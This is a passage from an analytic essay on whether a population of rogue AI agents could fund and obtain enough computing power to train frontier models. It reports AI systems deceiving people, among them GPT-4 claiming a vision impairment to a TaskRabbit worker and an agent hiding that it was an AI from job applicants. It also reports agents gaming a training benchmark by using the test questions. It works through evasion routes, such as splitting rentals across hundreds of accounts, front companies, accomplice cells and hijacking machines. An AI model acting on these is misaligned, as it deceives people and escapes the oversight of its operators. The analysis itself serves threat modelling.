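Lawful companies do not engage in fraud or extortion, so competition from them would not remove the surplus there. The sums are also large. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, mostly from fraud, including more than $6.5 billion from investment scams. Banks and other financial firms reported $734 million in ransomware payments for the same year to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

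Renting 29,000 H100s at the November 2026 price would cost about $750 million a year. That is slightly more than all the ransomware payments in the Treasury's count, but less than 5% of the losses reported to the FBI. So the criminal market is big enough to pay for a very large cluster, if the agents could capture a substantial share of it.

Agents that turned to crime would face competition there too. Criminal gangs can download the same open-weight models, and they already have experience, contacts and ways of moving money. Victims' losses also overstate what criminals can spend, because launderers and other helpers take a cut and investigators can trace and freeze some of the payments. Criminal income doesn't grow reliably either. The Treasury's ransomware figure fell by about a third from its 2023 level of $1.1 billion, after police action against two of the largest gangs.

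A single huge theft would let the agents skip the slow doublings. The money stolen from Bybit would have rented 29,000 H100s for two years, if the thieves could have spent all of it that way. But experienced state hackers carried out that theft, and an agent that could repeat it would already be far more capable than the ones that have so far earned a little over a dollar an hour.

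## Recruiting human accomplices

Even an agent with money would need people for some things. It has no legal identity, so it can't sign a lease, own a company or pass a bank's identity check in its own name. It can't take delivery of a server, plug it in or replace a failed part. It also lacks the access that employees get through their jobs, such as a door pass or the trust of colleagues. Many people would help with these things for pay.

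Some recruits would not know they were working for an AI. Others would know and help for the money, and a few might help because they were attached to the AI or believed in its cause. There is good evidence that people will work for an AI, knowingly or not, but very little evidence that they will take serious risks for one out of sympathy.

### The CAPTCHA test of 2023

The best-known case of an AI recruiting a person comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* contains the log. GPT-4 had to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who soon opened the account. When the worker later asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and he kept helping.

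GPT-4 had more help than retellings tend to mention. The researchers told it to hire a person and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. One of them also operated the browser, following its instructions. When GPT-4 met a CAPTCHA while logging in to the new account, it planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint to ask the worker. The worker solved two CAPTCHAs, but the second answer arrived too late and GPT-4 never logged in. The test is good evidence that a worker may accept a weak excuse, but not that GPT-4 could have recruited anyone unaided.

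### Workers who do not know

By 2026 agents could do the recruiting themselves. In April Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, opened a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit, which it had not done by August. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that doing so would make them harder to hire. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how an agent at the company's Swedish café recruited a barista in much the same way.

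However, Luna relied on the legal identity of Andon Labs, which signed the three-year lease and formally employs the shop's staff. An agent in hiding would have to find someone else to do both.

For smaller jobs, an agent can use RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for agents to hire people. An agent searches worker profiles or posts a job, and the site holds the payment until the work is done. According to Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

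RentAHuman has far more workers than work. It advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December. In April, the latest count of finished jobs that Daily Friend (2026), a South African news site, could find was 5,500, from February. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) also notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer rather than independently.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied 303 job posts on the site. The median pay was $25. A third of the posts came through software rather than the website, although a person may have been behind some of those. The site's data labelled nearly all the posters as human, including every one that used software, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a human or an AI had posted a job.

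Workers sometimes guess that they have been hired by an AI even when it does not tell them. An agent called Bengt hired a man to assemble a gym without mentioning that it was an AI, and the man worked it out from its voice on the phone. He thought it was funny and did the job.

People who don't know what an agent is planning are useful for single errands because they have little to tell the police. But jobs that raise no questions usually achieve little. Someone will photograph a shopfront for $25 without asking why, while someone asked to receive forty servers, install them in a rented building and keep quiet about it will probably want to know who the customer is.

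### Paid accomplices who know

Knowing that their boss is an AI doesn't seem to bother people much, though that is different from knowing that the work is illegal. An employee of Luna's told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he'd ever had, partly because his manager was "a damn near non-entity".

One of Luna's workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. As Stan recounts, Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the lab then dismissed the worker. An agent that supervises a shop assistant this loosely would have trouble with an accomplice who was holding its money or hardware.

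Some evidence suggests that people will apply for dubious work. Mehta and Deshkumar found that a post offering $150 for each verified account on a financial platform drew 35 applications. Another poster offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to impersonate someone in job interviews and daily meetings, and a related post drew 72 applications. Either poster may have been a person rather than an AI agent, and the applications don't show that anyone committed a crime. Of the 37 posts marked as completed, 35 had no record of anyone being hired.

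The law gives recruits a reason to avoid knowing too much about a job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that a worker's liability probably depends on what the worker knew, because criminal law generally treats someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime as an innocent agent. Krook proposes holding workers strictly liable where the risks are common knowledge. This would make careful people ask more questions before taking a job, and agents might have to pay more to hire careless people.

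### Sympathisers

The clearest case of someone acting on a chatbot's behalf is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. He said that LaMDA asked for a lawyer and that he invited one to talk to it. He also published conversations with the model. Google suspended him in June and dismissed him the next month. An insider is useful mainly for their access, which Lemoine lost by going public. Someone who shared his belief but kept quiet would have kept that access and might have been able to do more, including taking a model's weights.

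Attachment to an AI is much more common than commitment like Lemoine's. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. But complaining to a company is legal and requires no sacrifice.

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, a young British man with a mental illness, told a companion chatbot he had created on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail acted, but the plan was his own. Such encouragement is dangerous, but an AI agent trying to bootstrap itself would also have to choose its helper's goal and keep an unstable person reliable for months.

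Strangers have been less responsive. The mathematician Hannah Fry and her collaborators gave an agent called Cass a mug shop and said they would delete it unless it sold something by 9 a.m. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and would lose its memory at the deadline. It sold nothing (Human Resources Director, *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself*, 2026). One night of appeals is weak evidence that strangers won't help an agent, though. Chail had talked to his chatbot at length before he acted, and a population of agents that earned money by running companion chatbots could build similar relationships with many people at once. There is no known case of a population doing this.

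### What human-run schemes earned

Courts have already dealt with schemes that needed the same kinds of help. North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities, and helpers in the United States make them appear to be based there. An AI agent could in principle replace the North Korean worker if it could do the job.

Christina Chapman ran one such operation from her home in Arizona. She accepted the laptops that employers sent to their supposed new staff, installed remote-access software and filled in identity forms (Fortune, 2025). The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023, according to *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (Apostol, 2025). It ended when agents searched her home and seized about 90 laptops. She had allegedly shipped another 49 computers abroad, according to SecurityWeek.

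*Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (IRS, 2025) reports a sentence of eight and a half years. The US Department of Justice reports a nine-year sentence for Kejia Wang, who ran similar "laptop farms" with Zhenxing Wang and used the identities of at least 80 Americans. In October 2026, prosecutors charged 14 people in a third case, including two Americans accused of being the scheme's main helpers in the United States (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*).

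| Helpers | Employers | Money obtained | Average per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | $17.1 million | $55,000 |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | more than 100 | more than $5 million | about $50,000 |
| Two Americans charged in 2026 | about 70 | more than $3 million | about $43,000 |

These sums are large for a population of agents. Renting an H100 for a year costs about $26,000 at the November 2026 price, so the average employer in each scheme paid enough to rent between one and a half and just over two H100s for a year. This is much more than the dollar or so an hour that agents earned in the trials of vending machines and blog posts. But the workers in these schemes were people with technical skills, who had to pass interviews and then keep their employers satisfied.

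These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Chapman's scheme brought in $5.7 million a year, enough to rent about 220 H100s. Renting 29,000 would take about 130 such schemes at once, even if the helpers were paid nothing.

The scheme lasted three years, which is a long time for one of its kind and gives some support to the view that agents could find reliable human help. The way it collapsed counts against that view. Photographs from the search show that Chapman had labelled each laptop with the company and the stolen identity it belonged to, so one search gave investigators a guide to much of the scheme.

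Newer operations may be more spread out. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September and seized 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per home. Spreading the devices out means that losing one home does much less damage, but the organisers have to recruit forty households instead of one. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived. North Korea can keep recruiting because its organisers are out of reach of American police. AI agents would also be hard to arrest, though police could still seize their machines and freeze their money.

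Chip smuggling involves far more money per person. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in a case over exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. The scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025, and investigators traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China that helped fund it. In seven months, Hsu and a few associates handled more than nine times what Chapman's scheme took in over three years.

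### Whether accomplices scale

Agents could probably recruit hundreds of people for errands. They may not be able to recruit hundreds who know something important, because each is a possible witness. Suppose each recruit has a 2% chance per year of exposing the operation by talking, getting caught or making a mistake. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 10% with five recruits, 55% with 40 and 87% with 100. The 2% is a guess, and the calculation treats the recruits as independent.

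A natural response is to divide the population into cells, so that each recruit knows about only one small part. Defenders of the replication scenario have suggested dozens or hundreds of cells. If one is exposed, the agents lose only that cell, and the network survives if they can replace cells faster than they lose them. This seems plausible for a population whose only goal is to keep running and earning money.

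Recruiting accomplices works much less well for buying a large cluster. Someone has to sign the contract, either personally or for a front company, and that person will know roughly how much the agents are spending and where the chips are. At $50,000 each, 29,000 chips would cost $1.45 billion, about nine times the value of the chips in Hsu's case. Splitting the order among nine buyers would limit the damage from any one arrest, but each buyer would have to be credible enough to place an order of about $160 million.

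The agents would also have to trust these buyers. A buyer who kept the servers would have little to fear from a customer that can't sue or go to the police. Agents can also be easy to cheat. Fry, using a different phone number, posed as a software engineer called George. Fry's team introduced Cass to George and told it not to share anything sensitive with him. When George claimed that Cass would lose its memory unless it disclosed everything, Cass gave him its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. Other agents are warier. Lichtenberg reports that one of Andon Labs' agents rejected a forged letter that named senior staff. Still, a population of agents spending a billion dollars would attract fraudsters much more determined than a team making a video.

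The few people able to buy chips on this scale also have other customers. A dealer willing to break the law can already sell to human smugglers, who can vouch for one another and offer repeat business. The agents would have to outbid those smugglers, and the dealer could still turn the agents in for a reward or a lighter sentence.

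## Obtaining chips when a few companies own most of them

Five companies own most AI chips, but this is a weaker obstacle for a population with money and a few accomplices than sceptics sometimes suggest. The 29,000 H100s that might train a frontier model in a few months are a tiny fraction of the chips those companies don't own. A bigger obstacle is that other people are already using nearly all of those remaining chips.

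### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had a combined computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Some of those chips were not yet installed. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters.

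Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the five largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

Among the leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory share their parent companies' chips with advertising, search and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the chips in operation if 16 million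 were running, or just over half on the 12 million estimate.

The stock has grown a lot since then. At 2.6 times a year, the growth rate Li gives in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it would now be approaching 50 million H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI's latest figures for each company's share are from the end of 2025, so that is the last date for which anyone can calculate how much the hyperscalers don't own.

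### A small share of a large remainder

The 29% of chips that the five hyperscalers don't own comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. A population would need 0.5% of them to have 29,000 H100s.

| Part of the stock at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 29,000 H100s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 0.15% |
| Chips in operation, if installation takes a quarter | 16 million | 0.18% |
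| Chips outside the five hyperscalers | 5.8 million | 0.5% |
| Chips that SpaceXAI uses | 615,000 | 4.7% |

The requirement looks even smaller next to new supply. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of 29,000 H100s about every 32 hours.

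Some of the hyperscalers' 71% can be rented too, because renting out chips is a large part of their business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, and says that Oracle mainly uses its chips to serve cloud customers. Ownership figures show which companies a customer would have to deal with, but give little indication of how many chips are for rent.

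Even as a few companies come to own a larger share of the world's chips, everyone else can still gain computing power. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their amount every year while the world total triples. Within five years, they would use about 80% of the total, but the total would have grown 243-fold, so everyone else would have about 50 times as much computing power as at the start. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue for that long without dramatic economic change. Even much slower growth in everyone else's computing power would help agents trying to match today's frontier, though not agents trying to keep up with the laboratories.

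### Why the remainder isn't available

The 5.8 million H100-equivalents belong to many owners, who have plans for them. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures in the newsletter *Weekly*. SpaceXAI had around 550,000 in its two Colossus data centres in Memphis. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave own many of the others and rent them to the laboratories and hyperscalers that dominate the rest of the market. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the remaining owners.

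Chips can become unavailable to other users without changing owners. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Those chips count towards the 29%, but nobody else can use them while the contract lasts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI also rents mostly through long-term contracts, so the chips it rents stay with it for years.

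Demand has been strong enough to keep most of the remaining chips in use. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Jaime Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The glut of unsold servers reported in late November may have eased the shortage.

Some chips are still available. If only 2% of the chips outside the hyperscalers were unrented at any moment, that would be 116,000 H100-equivalents, four times what the agents need. But they would be spread across hundreds of places, with a few servers or a rack in each, and they would have different owners and be free until different dates. Whether scattered chips can do the work of one cluster is a separate technical problem. If they can't, the agents need a large block in one place, and laboratories bid for nearly all of the large blocks that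 become available.

### Renting

Renting is the easiest way to get a small number of chips. A customer with a payment card and an online account can usually rent anything from one chip to a server of eight by the hour. An H100 cost $2.95 an hour in late November, so a server cost about $570 a day. The hourly price had fallen to the low $2s in 2024, but four years after the chip's release it is roughly back to what customers paid for one-year rentals in 2023.

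At this scale, cloud providers themselves run the main checks. They want to avoid stolen cards, unpaid bills and customers under sanctions, so they verify payment details and sometimes ask for identity documents. Models struggled with such checks in AISI's 2025 tests, but a human accomplice with a real passport could pass them easily. An identity check also confirms only who opened the account, not whether another person or an AI agent is using it.

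By mid-2025, American law had added little to this. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model with potential for malicious use, but it had not made the rule final. The proposal was aimed at foreign customers, so a population of agents with an American front company would have faced fewer checks than one whose front company was foreign.

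Larger orders are harder to place because a provider renting out thousands of chips for months wants a contract, a credit check and often a deposit, and its sales staff will talk to the customer. The agents could instead spread their order over many small accounts. If each account could hold 64 chips before the provider asked for a contract, 29,000 chips would take about 450 accounts. If providers closed 5% of these a month, the agents would have to replace about 23 accounts and 1,500 chips every month during the training run.

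The agents can keep their access for as long as they pay and the provider tolerates them. That could be years for one server, but for a big cluster they would be competing with customers who have much more money. The Colossus deal costs at most $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, and probably much less, since the price includes part of a second data centre. Still, Anthropic can outbid almost anyone. Its spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Renting 29,000 H100s for a year would cost about a week of that spending.

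I estimate that a population of agents with steady income but no credible company behind it could in practice rent at most a few hundred to a few thousand chips.

 That range is a guess, since nobody has tested it.

### Buying

Buying chips removes the risk that a provider will close the account. AI chips generally last several years, and the owner keeps them until they break or the police seize them. Buying costs much more up front than renting. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, and the server, networking and building bring the total to roughly the $50,000 used earlier.

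The chips usually come in servers of eight. A front company could plausibly buy a few servers, or a few dozen, without attracting much attention. It would need a site with enough power, because each server draws about 10 kilowatts continuously. Installation would also take time. Even CoreWeave, whose business is running such servers, needed about three months to get new hardware working in early 2025, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

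Buying second-hand would give the agents more chips to choose from. Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and closely related H200s by the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales data, and 29,000 would be less than 1% of them. More should reach the used market as owners upgrade to newer models. Older chips are harder to get in the numbers a big cluster needs, because matching 29,000 H100s would take 92,000 A100s, a tenth of all that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023.

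Export controls are the main legal restriction on buying chips, but they would not stop agents from using chips inside the United States. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export chips such as the A100 and H100 to China, and it later extended the controls to more chips and more countries. An American company that buys servers and installs them in Ohio needs no export licence, even if AI agents secretly control the company. The United States also has most of the chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there, compared with about 10% to China.

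Export controls matter more to a population of agents whose helpers are in a restricted country. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the controls. According to Epoch AI's data, it has about 15% of an H100's rated speed and sells for about half the price, so a buyer would pay over three times as much for the same arithmetic. The alternative is smuggling, which works on a large scale. According to Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $50,000 a chip, that would be about 60,000 H100s, twice what the agents need.

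This smuggling is the best evidence that somebody can obtain tens of thousands of chips while hiding who they are for. But the smugglers' customers already had the money to pay, and agents would first have to earn or steal it.

### Hijacking

Agents that hijack chips pay no rent and don't have to pass identity checks. Criminals already take over other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, and in October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attempt to have an AI agent do it. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers sent the agent's full instructions to a Symantec decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. The agent would use hijacked models to plan attacks, steal login details and install mining software, running for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

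The agent would have run on one victim's AI model and mined on other victims' machines. This arrangement is close to what would suit a self-supporting population of agents. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, points out that it also hides the operators and protects them from account bans. But people built the agent and set its goals, and the decoy never carried out the instructions it received. The 100,000 steps are a design limit, so the report doesn't show how far the agent got or how much it earned.

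An exposed model is also of limited use for bootstrapping. An agent could use it to reason at someone else's expense, but not to train anything or load different weights. For that, the agent must control the machine running the model, and the machine needs the right chips. Many machines hijacked for cryptocurrency mining lack them. The mining script that Symantec captured, for example, seems to have been meant for camera servers.

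The number of machines available to hijack is large for a criminal but small for an AI laboratory. One mining operation infected more than 3,400 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. If each had contained an A100, which is very unlikely, together they would have matched about 1,100 H100s, or 4% of the 29,000. SecurityWeek reports 175,000 exposed machines running open-weight models, some of them on home networks. Most of these probably have modest hardware, since people often run small models on whatever computer they own.

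Hijackers also compete with each other for machines. A single Symantec decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from people or programs looking for models to exploit. An agent that found a good machine might discover that somebody else's cryptocurrency miner was already running on it.

How long access lasts depends on what the agent does with it. Compare the Cloud's *Open-Source AI Servers Hijacked with Cryptominers and Infostealers for Over a Year* describes a campaign that lasted more than a year and went through at least 14 versions of its malware, but the attackers may have controlled any one server for much less time. Owners of expensive chips have a strong reason to look for intruders. At the November price, a company that lost the use of 1,000 H100s would lose about $70,000 a day, and its staff would ask why their jobs weren't running.

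### Why household devices add little

Consumer devices are easier to hijack and far more numerous than data-centre chips, but they make poor substitutes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that two million television boxes would match some 40 H100s. At that rate, matching 29,000 H100s would take about 1.45 billion boxes.

Gaming computers are much more powerful, so memory becomes the first difficulty. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the machine must store the corrections to each weight as well as the weight itself. A 27-billion-weight model therefore needs 432 gigabytes, which fits on six H100s or 18 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. The 18 gaming cards would have no room left for the data, and a frontier model would be many times larger.

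Those 18 computers have to exchange results over home internet connections. Sending all the model's weights once, at two bytes each, takes about six hours at an upload speed of 20 megabits a second. Chips in the same data-centre server can do it in a fraction of a second. Training methods that exchange less data would narrow this gap but not close it.

Home computers are also not always available. People switch them off at night, start games that need the graphics card, or reinstall the operating system because the fan keeps running. If each of the 18 were available 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 18 would be available at once only 15% of the time. Spare machines could fill in, but each would first have to receive its part of the model over the same slow connection. If owners cleaned up or replaced 5% of the hijacked computers each day, half of the original machines would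 be gone within two weeks.

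## Improving open-weight models by fine-tuning and distillation

Agents can get a better model without a large cluster. They can download one, train their current model on a modest amount of extra data, or train it on a stronger model's outputs. Downloading is nearly free, and some useful training runs cost only tens of dollars.

### Waiting for the next release

The easiest way for agents to upgrade is to switch to a newer open-weight model. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes copied itself, while its predecessor of the same size never did. Agents running the older model could have gained this ability just by downloading the newer one, which is 70 gigabytes.

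How capable a model the agents can download depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The gap on that index was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

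Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and measures an open model's lag as the time since the first publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

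Open-weight models also lag further behind the frontier in hacking, which matters for agents that try to steal chips or weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

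Benchmarks with public questions may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably a better guide to how an agent would handle unfamiliar work.

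These figures describe the best open-weight models, which are too big for a modest agent to run. Ergo has roughly a trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. That would fill seven H100s, which in practice means renting a server of eight for about $570 a day. A population of agents could afford a few such servers, but not one for every agent. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from at most a year earlier.

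If companies keep publishing weights at this pace, a population of agents can therefore reach today's frontier level without training anything. A few well-equipped agents would get there in months, and agents running on single chips perhaps in a year. This nearly satisfies the absolute claim. But everyone else, including the people trying to remove the agents, gets the same models on the same day.

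### Fine-tuning on one chip

A downloaded model is built for general use. Agents might want to improve it at tasks its developer had no reason to teach, such as keeping a hidden business going, and fine-tuning is the usual way to do so.

Fine-tuning a 27-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 realistically runs at about a fifth of its rated 8-bit speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so one chip could do the arithmetic in about 11 hours, which costs $33 at the November rental price. Memory is the harder problem, because adjusting every weight of a model this size takes six H100s.

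Low-rank adapters avoid most of this. A language model consists mainly of large tables of numbers called matrices. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to an existing matrix *W*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. Training changes only *B* and *A* and leaves *W* fixed.

Suppose *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, which makes 25 million weights. If *B* is 5,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 5,000, together they have 160,000 weights, or 0.64% as many. A 27-billion-weight model made entirely of matrices the size of *W* would have 1,080 of them, and their adapters would have about 173 million weights in total. Training the adapters takes about 3 gigabytes of memory, on top of 54 gigabytes for the original model. This fits on one 80-gigabyte chip with some room left for data.

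Adapters are also easy to share. One agent can train an adapter and send it to the rest of the population as a file of about 350 megabytes. Uploading it takes a little over two minutes on a home connection at 20 megabits a second, compared with six hours for the full model. But an adapter has limited room for new material, so it suits a narrow skill or a change of style better than a large body of new knowledge.

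Somebody also has to choose the data and run the training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents do this. Each agent gets ten hours on one H100, about $30 of computing, to improve a small model's score on a particular test. The models have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the seven tests cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a weighted average score of 7.5% for the starting models and 23.5% after Grok 4.5 had trained them. The developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%.

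An agent can do much better on one narrow skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, higher than the official version's score. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Grok 4.5 are much stronger than a modest agent.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the official version instead of training their own. A real population of agents would be sensible to download the official version. Training on the test questions would be self-defeating, because the agents would adopt an upgrade that improved their test scores but not their abilities.

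### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Fine-tuning needs good examples to copy. Reinforcement learning can do without them if a program can check the model's answers, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. A common version, according to *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026), has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt relative to the others.

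Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. If a success earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of +1.73 and each failure a score of −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

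If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time produces a useful mix of successes and failures in 94% of groups of eight. At a 1% success rate, only 8% of groups contain such a mix. So the method is good at making an occasional success reliable, but slow to teach a skill the model completely lacks.

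It also costs more than copying examples, because generating the attempts costs money. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, would total 800 million tokens. Generating them would cost about $510 at $0.64 per million tokens, the higher of Ornn's two figures for running an open model on a rented H100. Training a 27-billion-weight model on them would add about $270. If each attempt took a million tokens instead, as a long job for a client might, the total would rise from about $780 to about $78,000.

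An agent's bank balance can also be checked, but it would be a poor training signal. It might take weeks to find out whether a strategy worked, each failure would cost real money, and luck would account for much of the difference between attempts. Agents could practise on simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench, but they would learn to deal with simulated customers rather than real ones.

### Copying a stronger model

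Distillation replaces the checker with a teacher. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the original form of distillation, the training adjusts the student until its probabilities match the teacher's. The quantity it reduces is a divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A standard choice is

*D* = Σ *q*(*v*) ln [*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)],

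where *q*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *p*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "The agent paid the" and the teacher gives "rent" 70% and "bill" 30%, while the student gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. It falls to zero only when the student also gives 70% and 30%. This version mainly penalises a student for leaving out things the teacher might write. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that swapping *p* and *q* mainly penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't.

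Matching probabilities requires access to them, which agents have for any open-weight teacher they can run. Customers of a closed model usually get only its written answers. Training on those answers also works, and is what people now often mean by distillation, but it gives the student less information per token. If the teacher writes "rent", the student learns that "rent" was a good choice but not that "bill" would have been nearly as good.

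Both methods share a weakness if the student is trained only on the teacher's text. When the student writes by itself, it makes mistakes the teacher wouldn't have made, and then has to continue from text unlike what it saw in training. Errors therefore build up over long answers. If the student had a 0.1% chance of making such a mistake at each token, 86% of its 2,000-token answers would contain at least one.

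On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the objective as the average divergence between teacher and student over every position in the student's own answer. In the variant that needs the least compute, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most common in earlier work, the teacher scores only the token the student chose. The loss is ln *p* − ln *q*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave that token. If the student gave it 60% and the teacher 3%, the loss is 3.0, which strongly discourages the student from choosing it again. A 10,000-token answer gives the student 10,000 scores to learn from, compared with the single score at the end in reinforcement learning.

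*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a teacher can become unreliable, and its marks less useful, when it has to continue from a student's mistake. The student also keeps changing, so the teacher has to mark fresh answers throughout training. Because the method needs the teacher's probabilities, agents could apply it fully only with open-weight teachers. They could get written corrections or criticism from a closed model instead.

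### What small training runs have achieved

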